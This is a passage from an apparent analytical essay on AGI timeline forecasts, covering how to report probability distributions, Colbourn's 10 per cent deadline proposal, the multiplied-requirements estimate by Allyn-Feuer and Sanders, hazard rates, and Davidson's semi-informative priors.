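With the median and the 90 per cent date instead, the same steps give s = ln(100 / 12) / 1.282 = 1.65, z = −0.53 and a probability of 30 per cent. This curve reaches 10 per cent after 1.4 years, where Ord says three. The curve through his early dates reaches 90 per cent after 48 years instead of 100. No lognormal can match all three dates, because the ratio of the median to the 10 per cent date would have to equal the ratio of the 90 per cent date to the median. In Ord's forecast these ratios are 4 and 8.3, so the late side is even longer, relative to the early side, than a lognormal allows.

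Other families give the same lesson more strongly:

| Family | Through the 10% date and median: within 2 years | Within 5 years | Through the median and 90% date: within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 4.9% | 21% | 14% | 30% |
| Log-logistic | 5.5% | 20% | 14% | 29% |
| Weibull | 5.9% | 19% | 22% | 34% |
| Gamma | 5.7% | 19% | 26% | 37% |

Once a curve has to pass through Ord's early dates, the choice of distribution family hardly changes the near-term probabilities. All four families give close to a 20 per cent chance of arrival within five years and 5 or 6 per cent within two. When only a mean and a standard deviation were given, the two-year probability for "ten years, give or take five" ranged from 0.08 to 5.5 per cent, depending on the family.

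A cumulative probability never falls as the date gets later. If it is 10 per cent after three years, it is at most 10 per cent after two, and after five it must lie between 10 per cent and the 50 per cent it reaches at the median. These limits hold whatever the shape of the distribution, and when two known points on the curve are close together, the probabilities between them can vary little. The 90 per cent date does not limit the early probabilities in this way. Ord could move it from 100 years to 300 without changing any probability before 2038.

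A symmetric spread loses this information. Ord's interval is 97 years wide, so someone might shorten his forecast to "12 years, give or take 48". A normal curve with that middle and that 80 per cent range puts 38 per cent of its probability before today. Its probability of arrival within five years is 43 per cent if the part before today is counted, and 8 per cent if that part is removed and the rest rescaled. Ord's own figure is far from both, because almost all the width of his range is on the late side.

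Early percentiles need to be precise, though. Kokotajlo's 10 per cent date is "2027", which in March 2026 could mean about 10 to 22 months away. A lognormal fitted to that date and his January median of December 2030 gives a 27 per cent chance of arrival within two years if "2027" means the start of the year, and 13 per cent if it means the end. A forecaster whose 10 per cent date is so close should probably give a month.

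### Different statements about the same curve

Ord suspects that much of the argument about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar probability curves. Enthusiasts for AI and people worried about catastrophe both tend to stress that AI could transform the world within a few years. They need not think this likely, since even a modest chance of something so important is worth talking about. More cautious commentators reply that 10 to 20 years is more likely than just a few, and Ord says he agrees with both sides.

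The lognormal through his early dates, for example, gives a 10 per cent chance of arrival within three years and a 25 per cent chance of arrival between years 10 and 20. Two people could accept these probabilities and still seem to disagree, because one could truthfully say that transformative AI may come before the next election, and the other that arrival in the decade from 2036 is more than twice as likely.

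But plenty of real disagreement remains. Amodei's "almost certainly" by 2030 cannot describe the same curve as Ord's 1 in 5 within five years, even if the milestones differ somewhat. Kokotajlo and Ord also disagree. Ord calls their curves similar in shape, but his is broader, and stretching a curve moves its early dates later along with its late ones. Kokotajlo reaches 10 per cent after about one year, and Ord after three. Asking both sides for their probability by the same date is a quick way to find out whether they really disagree.

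### AI 2027 and the fate of a named year

Naming a year also puts the forecaster's credibility at risk. Academics may hope that listeners will take the year as a median, but Ord thinks most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. If the year passes without the predicted event, they may dismiss the forecaster and perhaps everyone associated with her. Ord expects some of this in 2027 because so many people have heard of the scenario *AI 2027*.

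When the scenario came out, 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode but no longer his median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which one of the scenario's authors wrote at the time, suggested thinking of it as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like". If that means events had about a 20 per cent chance of moving at least that fast, then by the team's own account 2027 would probably pass without the advances the scenario describes for that year. A detailed story must also include specifics that a bare forecast can leave open. Lifland told AXRP that the group wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that working through a specific hypothesis is useful even if it is unlikely.

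Newspapers left out much of this uncertainty when they reported a delay. At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. A week later, TechCentral.ie published *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026), with a subheading about a doomer timeline moving to 2030. Apart from the confusion of mode and median, the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had wrongly implied that it was once confident about 2027, and it added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. Even a sympathetic source, the page for Kokotajlo's podcast interview, gives his median at publication as 2027, although it was 2028 according to the project's own records. The medians moved earlier again in April, but there was no deadline to push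 back in January or bring forward in April.

It is hard to blame the newspapers alone, because the title contains a year and no probability. A reader has to find a footnote or a companion post to learn that the authors thought a later date more likely. A fair test of the scenario also has to consider how fast AI is progressing, not just whether events happen on time. In their August update, Lifland and his co-authors compared the scenario's predictions with events and estimated that AI was progressing 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the story. Someone who treats 2027 as a deadline will count that record as a failure.

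If a forecast named only the peak year of Kokotajlo's curve, there would be a 73 per cent chance, by his own estimate, that the year would pass without the event. People presumably keep naming a single year because it fits in a headline, and it may warn readers who would never look at a table of percentiles.

### Ways of reporting a range

Ord calls the 80 per cent interval a decent way to express the dates that someone finds credible. A broad forecast can also be reported in several other ways, and a ministry can learn more about the next few years from some than from others. The table applies them to Ord's forecast and assumes no shape between the stated points, except in the entries for the quartiles and the 5 per cent date. He has not published those, so they come from the lognormal through his early dates, which puts the 5 per cent date about 2 years away and the 25 per cent date about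 5.8.

| Format | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Median only | 0–50% | 0–50% |
| 80 per cent interval only | 0–10% | 10–90% |
| 80 per cent interval and median | 0–10% | 10–50% |
| Quartiles (25, 50 and 75 per cent dates) | 0–25% | 0–25% |
| Five percentiles (5, 25, 50, 75 and 95) | 0–5% | 5–25% |
| Probability for each period | Exact, if a period ends there | Exact, if a period ends there |
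| Chart of the whole curve | As exact as the reader's eye | As exact as the reader's eye |

An 80 per cent interval is quick to state and hard to mistake for a promise, but it doesn't show where the median falls. A listener who hears Ord's "3 to 100 years" may guess that his median is around 50 years, when it is 12. Stating the median as well fixes this and adds only one number.

Quartiles are familiar. American universities publish the 25th and 75th percentile test scores of their new students, and applicants can understand them. But quartiles are a poor choice for describing the chance of early arrival, because they don't show how the probability is spread within the earliest 25%. Five percentiles are much better for this, although few people will remember five dates after a conversation.

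A forecaster can reverse the usual question by choosing the dates and stating a probability for each period, so that a listener can't confuse a mode with a median. Ord splits Kokotajlo's curve by American presidential term, which suits people who plan around elections. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does something similar with a single date. It makes Anthropic's prediction more precise, then gives powerful AI about a 6 per cent chance of arriving by early 2027, which shows readers how surprised the author would be if it did. The weakness of this format is that the periods may not match the reader's decision. A company with a three-year lease, for example, learns little from a probability for the next ten years.

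A chart can show the probabilities for every date at once, and the AI Futures Project shows its members' curves for the automation of software engineering on its home page. On the usual kind of chart, however, the height of the curve shows how likely arrival is in each year, and the chance of arrival by a date is the area under the curve to the left of that date. Most readers will look at the peak, which brings back the confusion the chart was supposed to prevent. A chart of cumulative probability avoids this because its height at year 5 is the chance of arrival within five years.

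The best short summary for a ministry probably gives the chance of arrival within its own planning period, followed by the median and the 80 per cent interval. For Ord's forecast, that would be about a 1 in 5 chance within five years, a median of 2038, and an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years.

### How much width disagreement can justify

Ord's case for breadth depends on the word "peers". If one group of experts is clearly more reliable than another, a listener should lean towards it, and her range may become narrow again. Suppose forecaster A gives a 40 per cent chance of arrival within five years and forecaster B gives 2 per cent. Someone who gives A's view a weight of w should believe

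P(T ≤ 5) = w × 40% + (1 − w) × 2%.

With equal weights, the near-term probability is 21 per cent. If she gives A only a tenth of the weight, it falls to 5.8 per cent. Her overall distribution is broad in both cases, with some probability on A's early dates and some on B's late ones. Someone who accepts everything Ord says about breadth therefore still has to decide how far to trust the forecasters with short timelines, and the near-term probability depends mostly on that decision.

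There is some evidence for treating the two camps as comparable. Ord notes that since 2023 Kokotajlo's curve has shifted later and Erdil's earlier, roughly as one would expect if neither had been clearly right. Even people who share nearly all their evidence still disagree. Kokotajlo and Lifland work in the same small team and use the same model, yet in April their medians for the automation of coding were two years apart. When a reader commented on the August update that the two had not converged, one of the forecasters agreed that this was somewhat concerning. An outsider has little reason to feel sure when colleagues who talk every week cannot settle the question.

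Famous forecasts differ partly because they predict different milestones. Amodei was forecasting AI smarter than almost all humans, Erdil the automation of remote work, and Ord AI that could take over the world. Averaging their dates would widen the range just because their definitions differ. Disagreement among forecasters supports a broad range only when they forecast the same milestone, as Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil did in 2023.

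Agreement between forecasts can also mislead. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in August because extrapolations from three measures (the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up it gives programmers and the revenue of AI companies) pointed to nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, and based one of them partly on the opinions of Lifland and another researcher. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Agreement among these methods, or among these forecasters, is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

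A broader range of dates can raise or lower the chance of early arrival. The group's model put the chance that coding would be automated at 70 per cent by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60 and 80 per cent to allow for things the model might have missed. That widened his range by moving probability to later dates. Someone who had expected nothing before 2050 would instead raise their near-term figure if they took the disagreement seriously.

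### When listeners hear "no idea"

Ord imagines Kokotajlo explaining his curve to a clever policy maker. She replies that he has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away, and there is a 1 in 5 chance that even this range is wrong. Ord thinks this is a pretty good summary of both Kokotajlo's curve and his own. He grants that it understates how much information the distribution contains, but prefers it to "4 years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five.

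Ord also sees how a minister might abuse a broad range. If experts find every date from next year to the next century credible, she may feel free to plan for whichever one suits her. He compares her to a mayor who hears from experts that the volcano beside his town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, but carries on as normal because they also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord lists this among the most common mistakes about AI timelines and says officials have a duty to prepare for every period that experts take seriously.

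That answers the minister's reasoning well, but it does not show that she will reason better after hearing a wide range. The volcano example works because it contains a number. "We don't know when the volcano will erupt" would be just as true, but it would give the mayor no reason to do anything new this year. In the same interview, Ord recommends "we don't know" as the best single summary of when AI will arrive. That summary fits his forecast and Kokotajlo's equally well, although one gives a 10 per cent chance within three years and the other within one.

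## Whether the 10 per cent date should be the headline

If a ministry could get only one date from Ord or Kokotajlo, it would learn more about the next few years from the 10 per cent date than from the median. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global pause in AI development, thinks everyone should use the 10 per cent date as both the headline of a forecast and the deadline for preventing a catastrophe (*AI Risk timelines*, 2026). He first proposed this in 2022 and updated the proposal in January 2026.

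### The early date as a deadline

Colbourn expects AGI to automate AI research and quickly improve itself into superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone unless researchers first learn to control it, and he does not expect them to do so in 2026. So for him, prevention means a global treaty banning superintelligent AI.

Such a treaty is worth little if it comes after AGI. Governments that aim to finish it by the median date accept a 50 per cent chance of being too late, and aiming for the 10 per cent date reduces that chance to 10 per cent. For the invented forecaster with twenty futures, these deadlines are year 10 and year 3. Coastal engineers reason similarly when they build a sea wall for a rare storm instead of a typical winter.

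Colbourn adapts an analogy from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 50 years. In Colbourn's version, astronomers see a 10 per cent chance that an alien spacecraft will land this year. He thinks humanity would do far more about that than it now does about AGI, though he admits in a footnote that people might just argue endlessly about whether the probability was really 10 per cent.

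Ord does not explain why the line should be at 10 per cent. If the possible loss is extreme, the same reasoning seems to favour the 5 per cent date or the 1 per cent date. On the lognormal curve through Ord's early dates, the 5 per cent date is about two years away and the 1 per cent date about one year, compared with three years for the 10 per cent date. At a low enough percentile, the deadline is immediate whatever the forecast. Justifying 10 per cent would require weighing the expected loss against the drawbacks of acting early.

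### Where "10 per cent this year" comes from

Colbourn's title also puts the 10 per cent date in 2026. When a commenter on *AI Risk timelines* dismissed this as a fringe view, Colbourn replied that the figure came from thousands of people's estimates and bets on Metaculus and two prediction markets, Manifold and Kalshi. The company Goodheart Labs combines these sources in an online dashboard. According to *Timeline* (2026), an overview of AGI predictions, on 23 May 2026 the dashboard showed a median of 2031 and an 80 per cent interval of 2027 to 2043.

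Colbourn took his figure from the lower bound of that interval, which was 2027. According to the page he links to, AGI has roughly a 10 per cent chance of arriving before the lower bound, so he concluded that there was a 10 per cent chance of AGI in 2026.

That works only if "2027" means the first day of the year. Suppose that in January 2026 the true 10 per cent date was mid-2027 and the median was mid-2031. A lognormal fitted to these dates gives about a 5 per cent chance that AGI arrives in 2026. If the 10 per cent date was instead the end of 2027, with the same median, the chance falls to 1.5 per cent.

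In May the dashboard's lower bound was still 2027. On Colbourn's reading, this implied a 10 per cent chance for the last seven months of 2026, the same as it had implied for the whole year in January. Forecasters may have come to expect earlier arrival in between, but rounding is a simpler explanation. Colbourn concedes that other forecasts put the 10 per cent date in 2027, and replies that having only 18 months would still be a crisis. That is a fair answer for a treaty that would take years to negotiate, but it is less helpful to someone who wants the probability for 2026 itself.

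The dashboard also mixes milestones. *Timeline* notes that it combines differently worded questions about AGI with markets on the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. Epoch AI warns of the same problem in its own combined forecasts. Forecasts for different milestones can be years apart. At the end of 2025, the Metaculus community estimate for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2027. For Metaculus's more demanding question about general AI, *Timeline* gives a 25 per cent date of 2029 and a median of November 2033, as of February 2026.

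An average can hide differences between milestones. If an easy milestone has an 18 per cent chance of arriving this year, a hard one has a 2 per cent chance, and both count equally, the combined figure is 10 per cent, which matches neither milestone.

### Whether the milestone is dangerous

The commenter fergusq raised the most detailed objection to Colbourn's post, arguing that a system could meet all the criteria for the "weakly general" question without being dangerous, or even good at anything else. The criteria require a single system to pass a version of the Turing test, match humans on a test of ambiguous pronouns, score in the top quarter on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and finish the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

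Colbourn agreed that his post had left out a step, and added the claim that AGI would automate AI development. He also argued that a single system able to do such different tasks would have to be general. Fergusq answered that a company could further train an existing language model on exactly those tasks. Colbourn accepted the point but said that nobody seemed to have done so.

By the end they largely agreed that the forecast should be about automated AI research. Colbourn suggested the milestone of AI that does this research as well as the top staff of AI companies, but worried that the world might pass a point of no return before anyone could settle the question. Fergusq thought the milestone would be hard to define. Metaculus already has a question about AI that can build a programming system capable of writing speech-recognition software from scratch. Some commenters there argue that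 existing models meet the condition because they can follow standard recipes, although this would not lead to better AI.

Kokotajlo's curve suits Colbourn's argument better than the dashboard does. AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks could presumably do AI research, and Kokotajlo's 10 per cent date for it was 2027. But Kokotajlo is one forecaster with unusually short timelines, and Colbourn's appeal to thousands of forecasters does not support the 2027 date.

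### The cost of early warnings

A 10 per cent date passes without the event nine times out of ten, even if the forecaster is right. Suppose she correctly believes that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each of the next five years, if it has not arrived already, and she issues a warning every January. There is a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that she issues all five warnings and AGI does not arrive in any of those years.

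Her listeners should not conclude that she was wrong. If the true chance were only 1 per cent a year, five quiet years would have a probability of 95 per cent, just 1.6 times the probability at 10 per cent a year. Someone who at first found the two figures equally believable should still give the 10 per cent figure a 38 per cent chance of being right. But few people will do this calculation, and some will stop listening after the second or third warning. The word "deadline" is also easy to misread in the same way as the year in the title of *AI 2027*.

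Early percentiles also change over time. When 1,499 people had answered Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), their 25 per cent date was 10 October 2026 and their median was April 2030. By February 2026 the 25 per cent date had moved to 2029. A campaign built around the 2026 date would have had to explain the change.

On Colbourn's own figures, there is a 90 per cent chance that 2027 begins without AGI. His treaty would then still need advocates whom governments believe, so their credibility matters even though, as he could reply, it would be no use after a catastrophe. He can reduce the damage to it by always giving the probability with the date and saying in advance that the date will probably pass without AGI.

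### Whether the early date is harder to estimate

The 10 per cent date might also make a poor headline because forecasters cannot estimate it well. In his report on semi-informative priors for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, Davidson put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 8 per cent, but assumptions he found plausible gave anything from 1 to 18 per cent. He therefore could not tell whether his 10 per cent date came before 2036 or long after it.

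Whether the median is any easier depends on how one measures the error. Imagine that we could observe how long 100 comparable technologies took to arrive, and that the times followed the lognormal through Ord's early dates. The typical error in an estimated percentile date, as a proportion of that date, would be roughly

s × √(p(1 − p) / n) / φ(z),

where p is the percentile, n is 100 and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that percentile. With s = 1.08, this gives 14 per cent for the median and 18 per cent for the 10 per cent date. In years, however, the error would be about 1.6 for the median and only about half a year for the 10 per cent date, because that date is so much closer.

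No such sample exists for AGI, which makes the early date even less reliable. As in the example with one or four breakthroughs, much of the early probability can come from a picture of AI progress that the forecaster considers unlikely. Her 10 per cent date then depends on whether she gives that picture a weight of 5 or 15 per cent, and she may have little basis for choosing.

### The case for a much smaller probability

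Some critics reject the 10 per cent figure altogether. Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter on Colbourn's post, saw at most a 10 per cent chance of AGI in 2026 and, if it arrived, at most a 10 per cent chance of doom. A further commenter put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 far below 1 in 10,000.

The strongest reason for such scepticism is that a smooth curve puts probability on early dates regardless of what would have to happen by then. A lognormal may give AGI a 5 per cent chance within two years even if the necessary chip factories would take four years to build. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) starts from the requirements instead. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the essay for a contest whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10 and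 45 per cent.

The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already deployed at scale, and listed ten things that must happen by 2043. They estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied the probabilities.

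| Requirement | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
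| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

Their reasoning about depressions shows how they arrived at these numbers. If a severe depression happens once every 200 years, the chance of one in a 20-year period is about 10 per cent. They gave such a depression a 50 per cent chance of delaying AGI beyond 2043, so the chance of a depression derailing AGI by that date is 5 per cent.

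The lowest factor, 16 per cent, is about cost. They estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would need between one ten-thousandth of that and 10,000 times that. They also estimated that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and expected it to improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years.

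### What multiplication does to the answer

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that almost any list of ten probabilities will give a low product. Ten steps at 90 per cent each give 35 per cent, and twenty give 12 per cent. At 80 per cent each, ten steps give 11 per cent and twenty give 1.2 per cent. Their own ten steps have a geometric mean of 58 per cent, which would have to be 79 per cent for the product to reach 10 per cent.

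Splitting one step in two leaves the product unchanged if the two new probabilities multiply to the old one, so a long list is not in itself a mistake. The danger is that people give every step a moderate-sounding number, such as 80 per cent, however finely they have divided the problem.

Correlation between the steps makes this worse for anyone who forgets to use conditional probabilities. Imagine five steps, and suppose that in half of all possible futures AI research goes well and each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while in the other half each succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. Each step has a 50 per cent chance overall, and multiplying 50 per cent by itself five times gives 3 per cent. The correct answer is

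0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 30%.

If the first step succeeds, research is probably going well, so the probability of the second step rises to 82 per cent and the probabilities of later steps approach 90 per cent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they took account of this. They assumed that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build factories and power plants much faster than today. They also argued that AGI would make war and regulation more likely, so conditioning lowers some of their factors. Critics therefore have to show that particular numbers are too low, rather than just accuse them of a fallacy. The 46 per cent for chip production is a good candidate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. But by that step they have already assumed that AGI costs less than $25 an hour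 to run, which makes it much more likely that AGI would need relatively few wafers.

A good result in one step can also make up for a poor result in another. The cost of an hour of AI work is the computation it needs multiplied by the price of computation. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of meeting its target. Both will do so only 25 per cent of the time, but the total cost can still be low enough if one misses its target and the other beats its target by a larger factor. If errors in both directions are equally likely, the chance of an acceptable total is 50 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for this trade-off within their cost step, where they combine a range for software with a range for hardware. They allow less for trade-offs between steps, such as cleverer AI that can work with cruder robots.

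On routes that bypass the list, they reply that their steps do not assume any particular algorithm. Their one firm technical assumption is that transformative AGI by 2043 will almost certainly run on semiconductor chips made in expensive factories. The definition of transformative AGI includes low cost, so every route must meet that requirement.

A little doubt about the list greatly raises a figure as low as 0.4 per cent, as it did for the forecaster with the four breakthroughs. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in the method, and otherwise trusts a judge who says 20 per cent, should put the chance at 2.4 per cent, six times the original estimate.

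### The 2023 estimates after three years of progress

Since 2023, progress in AI has affected some of these steps much more than others. *Timeline* cites Anthropic's claim that its coding agent, Claude Code, now writes most of the company's code, although the amount of code written is a poor measure of productivity. It also reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system made a mathematical operation used in training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster. Both are relevant to the two software steps, and AlphaEvolve is also relevant to cost. Spending on data centres is relevant to chip production, and according to *Timeline*, spending in 2026 broadly matched a 2024 forecast that AI investment would exceed a trillion dollars a year by 2027. None of this makes cheap robots much more likely or a war over Taiwan less likely.

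Setting both software steps to 100 per cent and leaving the other eight unchanged raises the overall probability only to 1.7 per cent. Then raising the cost step from 16 to 60 per cent gives 6.2 per cent, and further raising the chip production step from 46 to 80 per cent gives 11 per cent.

Much of the gap between Colbourn's forecast and that of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders comes from the milestone. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that the judges were worried about AI that does many ordinary jobs at large scale. They noted that the cost of such work would not matter if a superintelligence could destroy humanity in a single attack, which is what Colbourn fears. AI that automates AI research does not need robot bodies or enough chips to replace most workers, and a company might pay far more than $25 an hour for it. Leaving out the steps for robots, chips and cost, and keeping the other seven at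 their 2023 values, gives 9 per cent by 2043. Setting both software steps to 100 per cent as well gives 38 per cent. These figures are rough, since the remaining probabilities assumed that the omitted steps had happened, and research AI cannot be arbitrarily expensive. But someone could accept most of the essay's numbers and still give a substantial probability to the AI that Colbourn fears, though by 2043 rather than this year.

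## How the yearly chance changes while nothing has happened

The forecaster who warned the public every January gave AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each new year if it had not already arrived. Some forecasters would instead raise this figure as the years passed, reasoning that AGI must be getting closer, while others would lower it because the problem was proving harder than they had expected. Anyone who has drawn a full probability curve has already committed to one of these reactions, perhaps without noticing.

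### Updating a forecast as time passes

Suppose t years have gone by without AGI. The probability that it arrives in the next w years is then

[F(t + w) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)].

The numerator is the original forecast's probability for those w years, and the denominator is its probability for everything after year t. The division removes the dates that have passed and scales up the rest. Statisticians call the result the hazard rate when the period is very short and the result is expressed per year. Using a period of a year or two gives a close enough approximation for most decisions.

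If five years pass without AGI, the invented forecaster can rule out six of her twenty futures. Two of the remaining fourteen have AGI in year 6 or year 7, so her chance of AGI in the next two years is 2/14, or 14 per cent, up from 5 per cent at the start. Her median has moved from year 10 to year 14 only because she ruled out those six futures, and it is now nine years away instead of ten.

Ord's forecast behaves the same way. The lognormal through his early dates gives a 5 per cent chance of transformative AI within two years. If those two years pass without it, the chance for the following two more than doubles, to 11 per cent, even though the median moves about ten months later.

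A hazard rate can also stay constant or fall. The yearly chance of dying rises with age for most of adult life, but *Human life is unlimited* (2017), a study of people who lived past 110, found that a constant rate fits the data well from that age on. Under that model, someone aged 113 is as likely to survive another year as someone aged 110. Under Lindy's law, the rate falls, so the longer a non-perishable thing such as a technology has lasted, the longer it is expected to keep lasting. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, shows that if the expected remaining time is proportional to the time already passed, lifetimes must follow a power law, a distribution with a very long tail.

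### Twenty years without AGI

A normal forecast with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of five puts 2.3 per cent of the probability beyond year 20 and 0.8 per cent beyond year 22. If twenty years pass without AGI, the chance that it arrives in the next two is therefore (2.3 − 0.8) / 2.3, or 64 per cent using unrounded inputs. The table gives the same calculation for other distribution families and dates. The exponential also has a mean of ten years, so its standard deviation must be ten rather than five.

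| Family | Next 2 years, from today | After 10 years without AGI | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, past removed | 3.3% | 31% | 64% | 83% |
| Gamma | 0.9% | 32% | 42% | 46% |
| Lognormal | 0.08% | 34% | 36% | 33% |
| Exponential | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

The normal curve suits a project like building a railway, where the amount of work is roughly known and many small delays average out. If the railway is already ten years late, there can't be much left to build. Applied to AGI, this reasoning makes a forecaster more confident that AGI is close the further it runs past her expected date. If it is thirty years late, she should probably doubt that the work was ever so predictable.

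With the gamma distribution, AGI requires four breakthroughs. After twenty years without AGI, three of them have probably been made. The chance of AGI within the next two years keeps rising but can never exceed 55 per cent, which is the chance of making a single breakthrough in that time.

The lognormal chance peaks at about 36 per cent around year 15 and then slowly declines. At first, the passing years bring the forecaster closer to the dates she considered likely. Later, she mainly learns from the delay that some factor was much worse than she thought, perhaps that AGI needs far more research than she had allowed for. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) found a similar pattern in the lifetimes of entries in knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. A lognormal fitted these lifetimes better than a Weibull in every experiment, and the hazard was falling for most of the observed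 range. The paper attributes this to a mix of entries with different typical lifetimes, in which the short-lived ones disappear first. AGI arrives only once, but a forecaster may have a similar mix of scenarios in mind, and as the years pass she discards those in which AGI was easy.

An exponential distribution gives AI the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived yet. It assumes that the years already passed have brought no progress, and they don't change the forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance because the forecaster was certain of it from the start. Few people believe this about AI research, where each result builds on earlier ones.

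### Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term

The same calculation can be done without assuming a family of distributions when probabilities for separate periods have been published. For example, Ord's *Broad timelines* splits Kokotajlo's curve for top-expert AI by US presidential term.

| Term | Original probability | Not yet used at the start of the term | Chance given no earlier arrival | Average per year |
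|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 100% | 28% | 11% |
| 2029–2033 | 35% | 72% | 49% | 15% |
| 2033–2037 | 13% | 37% | 35% | 10% |
| Later | 24% | 24% | | |

If the current term ends without such an AI, 72 percentage points of the original probability are left. The next term holds 35 of them, so its chance rises to 35/72, or 49 per cent. If that term also passes without one, 37 points are left and the following term holds 13 of them, a chance of 35 per cent. A ministry that took the 13 per cent directly from the old forecast in January 2033 would underestimate the chance for the coming term by a factor of almost three.

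Part of the jump from 28 to 49 per cent is because the current term had less than three years left when Ord wrote. The yearly averages allow for this, and they still rise and then fall. That fits Kokotajlo's view that AI progress may hit a long plateau. If experts still outperform AI in 2033, a plateau becomes a more likely explanation, which makes a breakthrough in any given year less likely.

These figures show how Kokotajlo should update if he learns only that the milestone has not been reached. By 2029 he will have learned much more, including how capable AI has become and how fast it is improving, and that may well matter more than the passing of the date.

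### When "never" is possible

A small probability of "never" has little effect on a forecast for the next two years. But each year that passes without arrival rules out a possible date, so "never" makes up a larger share of the remaining probability.

Suppose that in 2011 someone is 90 per cent sure that human-level AI will arrive eventually and, if it does, expects the date to follow a normal curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years. With p for the 90 per cent and G(t) for that normal curve, her probability that AI will ever arrive, given that it has not arrived by year t, is

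p × [1 − G(t)] / [1 − p × G(t)].

Her confidence is still 90 per cent in 2030 and 82 per cent in 2050, but it drops to 17 per cent by 2070 and 1 per cent by 2080. It falls late and sharply because almost all of the curve's probability lay before 2070. With a standard deviation of 17 years instead of ten, it would still be 52 per cent in 2070.

The near-term chance changes just as much. Adding the option of "never" lowers the normal curve's chance in 2070 that AI arrives within two years from 39 per cent to 7 per cent. It would also narrow the differences between families after twenty years without AGI. If each forecaster had given "never" 10 per cent at the start, the two-year chances for the normal, lognormal and exponential would be 11, 10 and 10 per cent instead of 64, 36 and 18 per cent. The closeness of these results is partly luck, but the normal curve's chance would always fall the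 most, because that curve leaves the least probability for late arrival.

A forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance to AGI taking several centuries will reason almost the same way for the first few decades as one who gives that chance to AGI never arriving.

### Davidson's rule for learning from failure

The field of AI began with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Building machines with general intelligence was one of its central aims from the start, but it has not yet produced AGI. In his 2021 *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson worked out what this record implies about the future. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how many people and how much computing power AI research used each year, and that AGI had not arrived. By AGI he meant computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

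Davidson started from Laplace's rule, counting each year as a trial. After n failures, the next trial has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. After 64 years without AGI, from 1957 to 2020, this gives a chance of 1/66 for 2021 and 20 per cent for the 16 years to the end of 2036. But the rule would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance in 1957 and a 91 per cent chance within the first ten years. The results also depend on the arbitrary choice of a year as the trial. With monthly trials, the chance within the first ten years would be 99 per cent.

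Davidson therefore replaced the 2 with a number N:

chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (N + n).

Before any trials, n is zero and the chance is 1/N, which he called the first-trial probability. It stands for how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried. His best guess was 1/300, so after 64 failures the chance for 2021 was 1/364. The chance of failing every year until the end of 2036 was

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%,

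because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. That leaves a 4.2 per cent chance of success.

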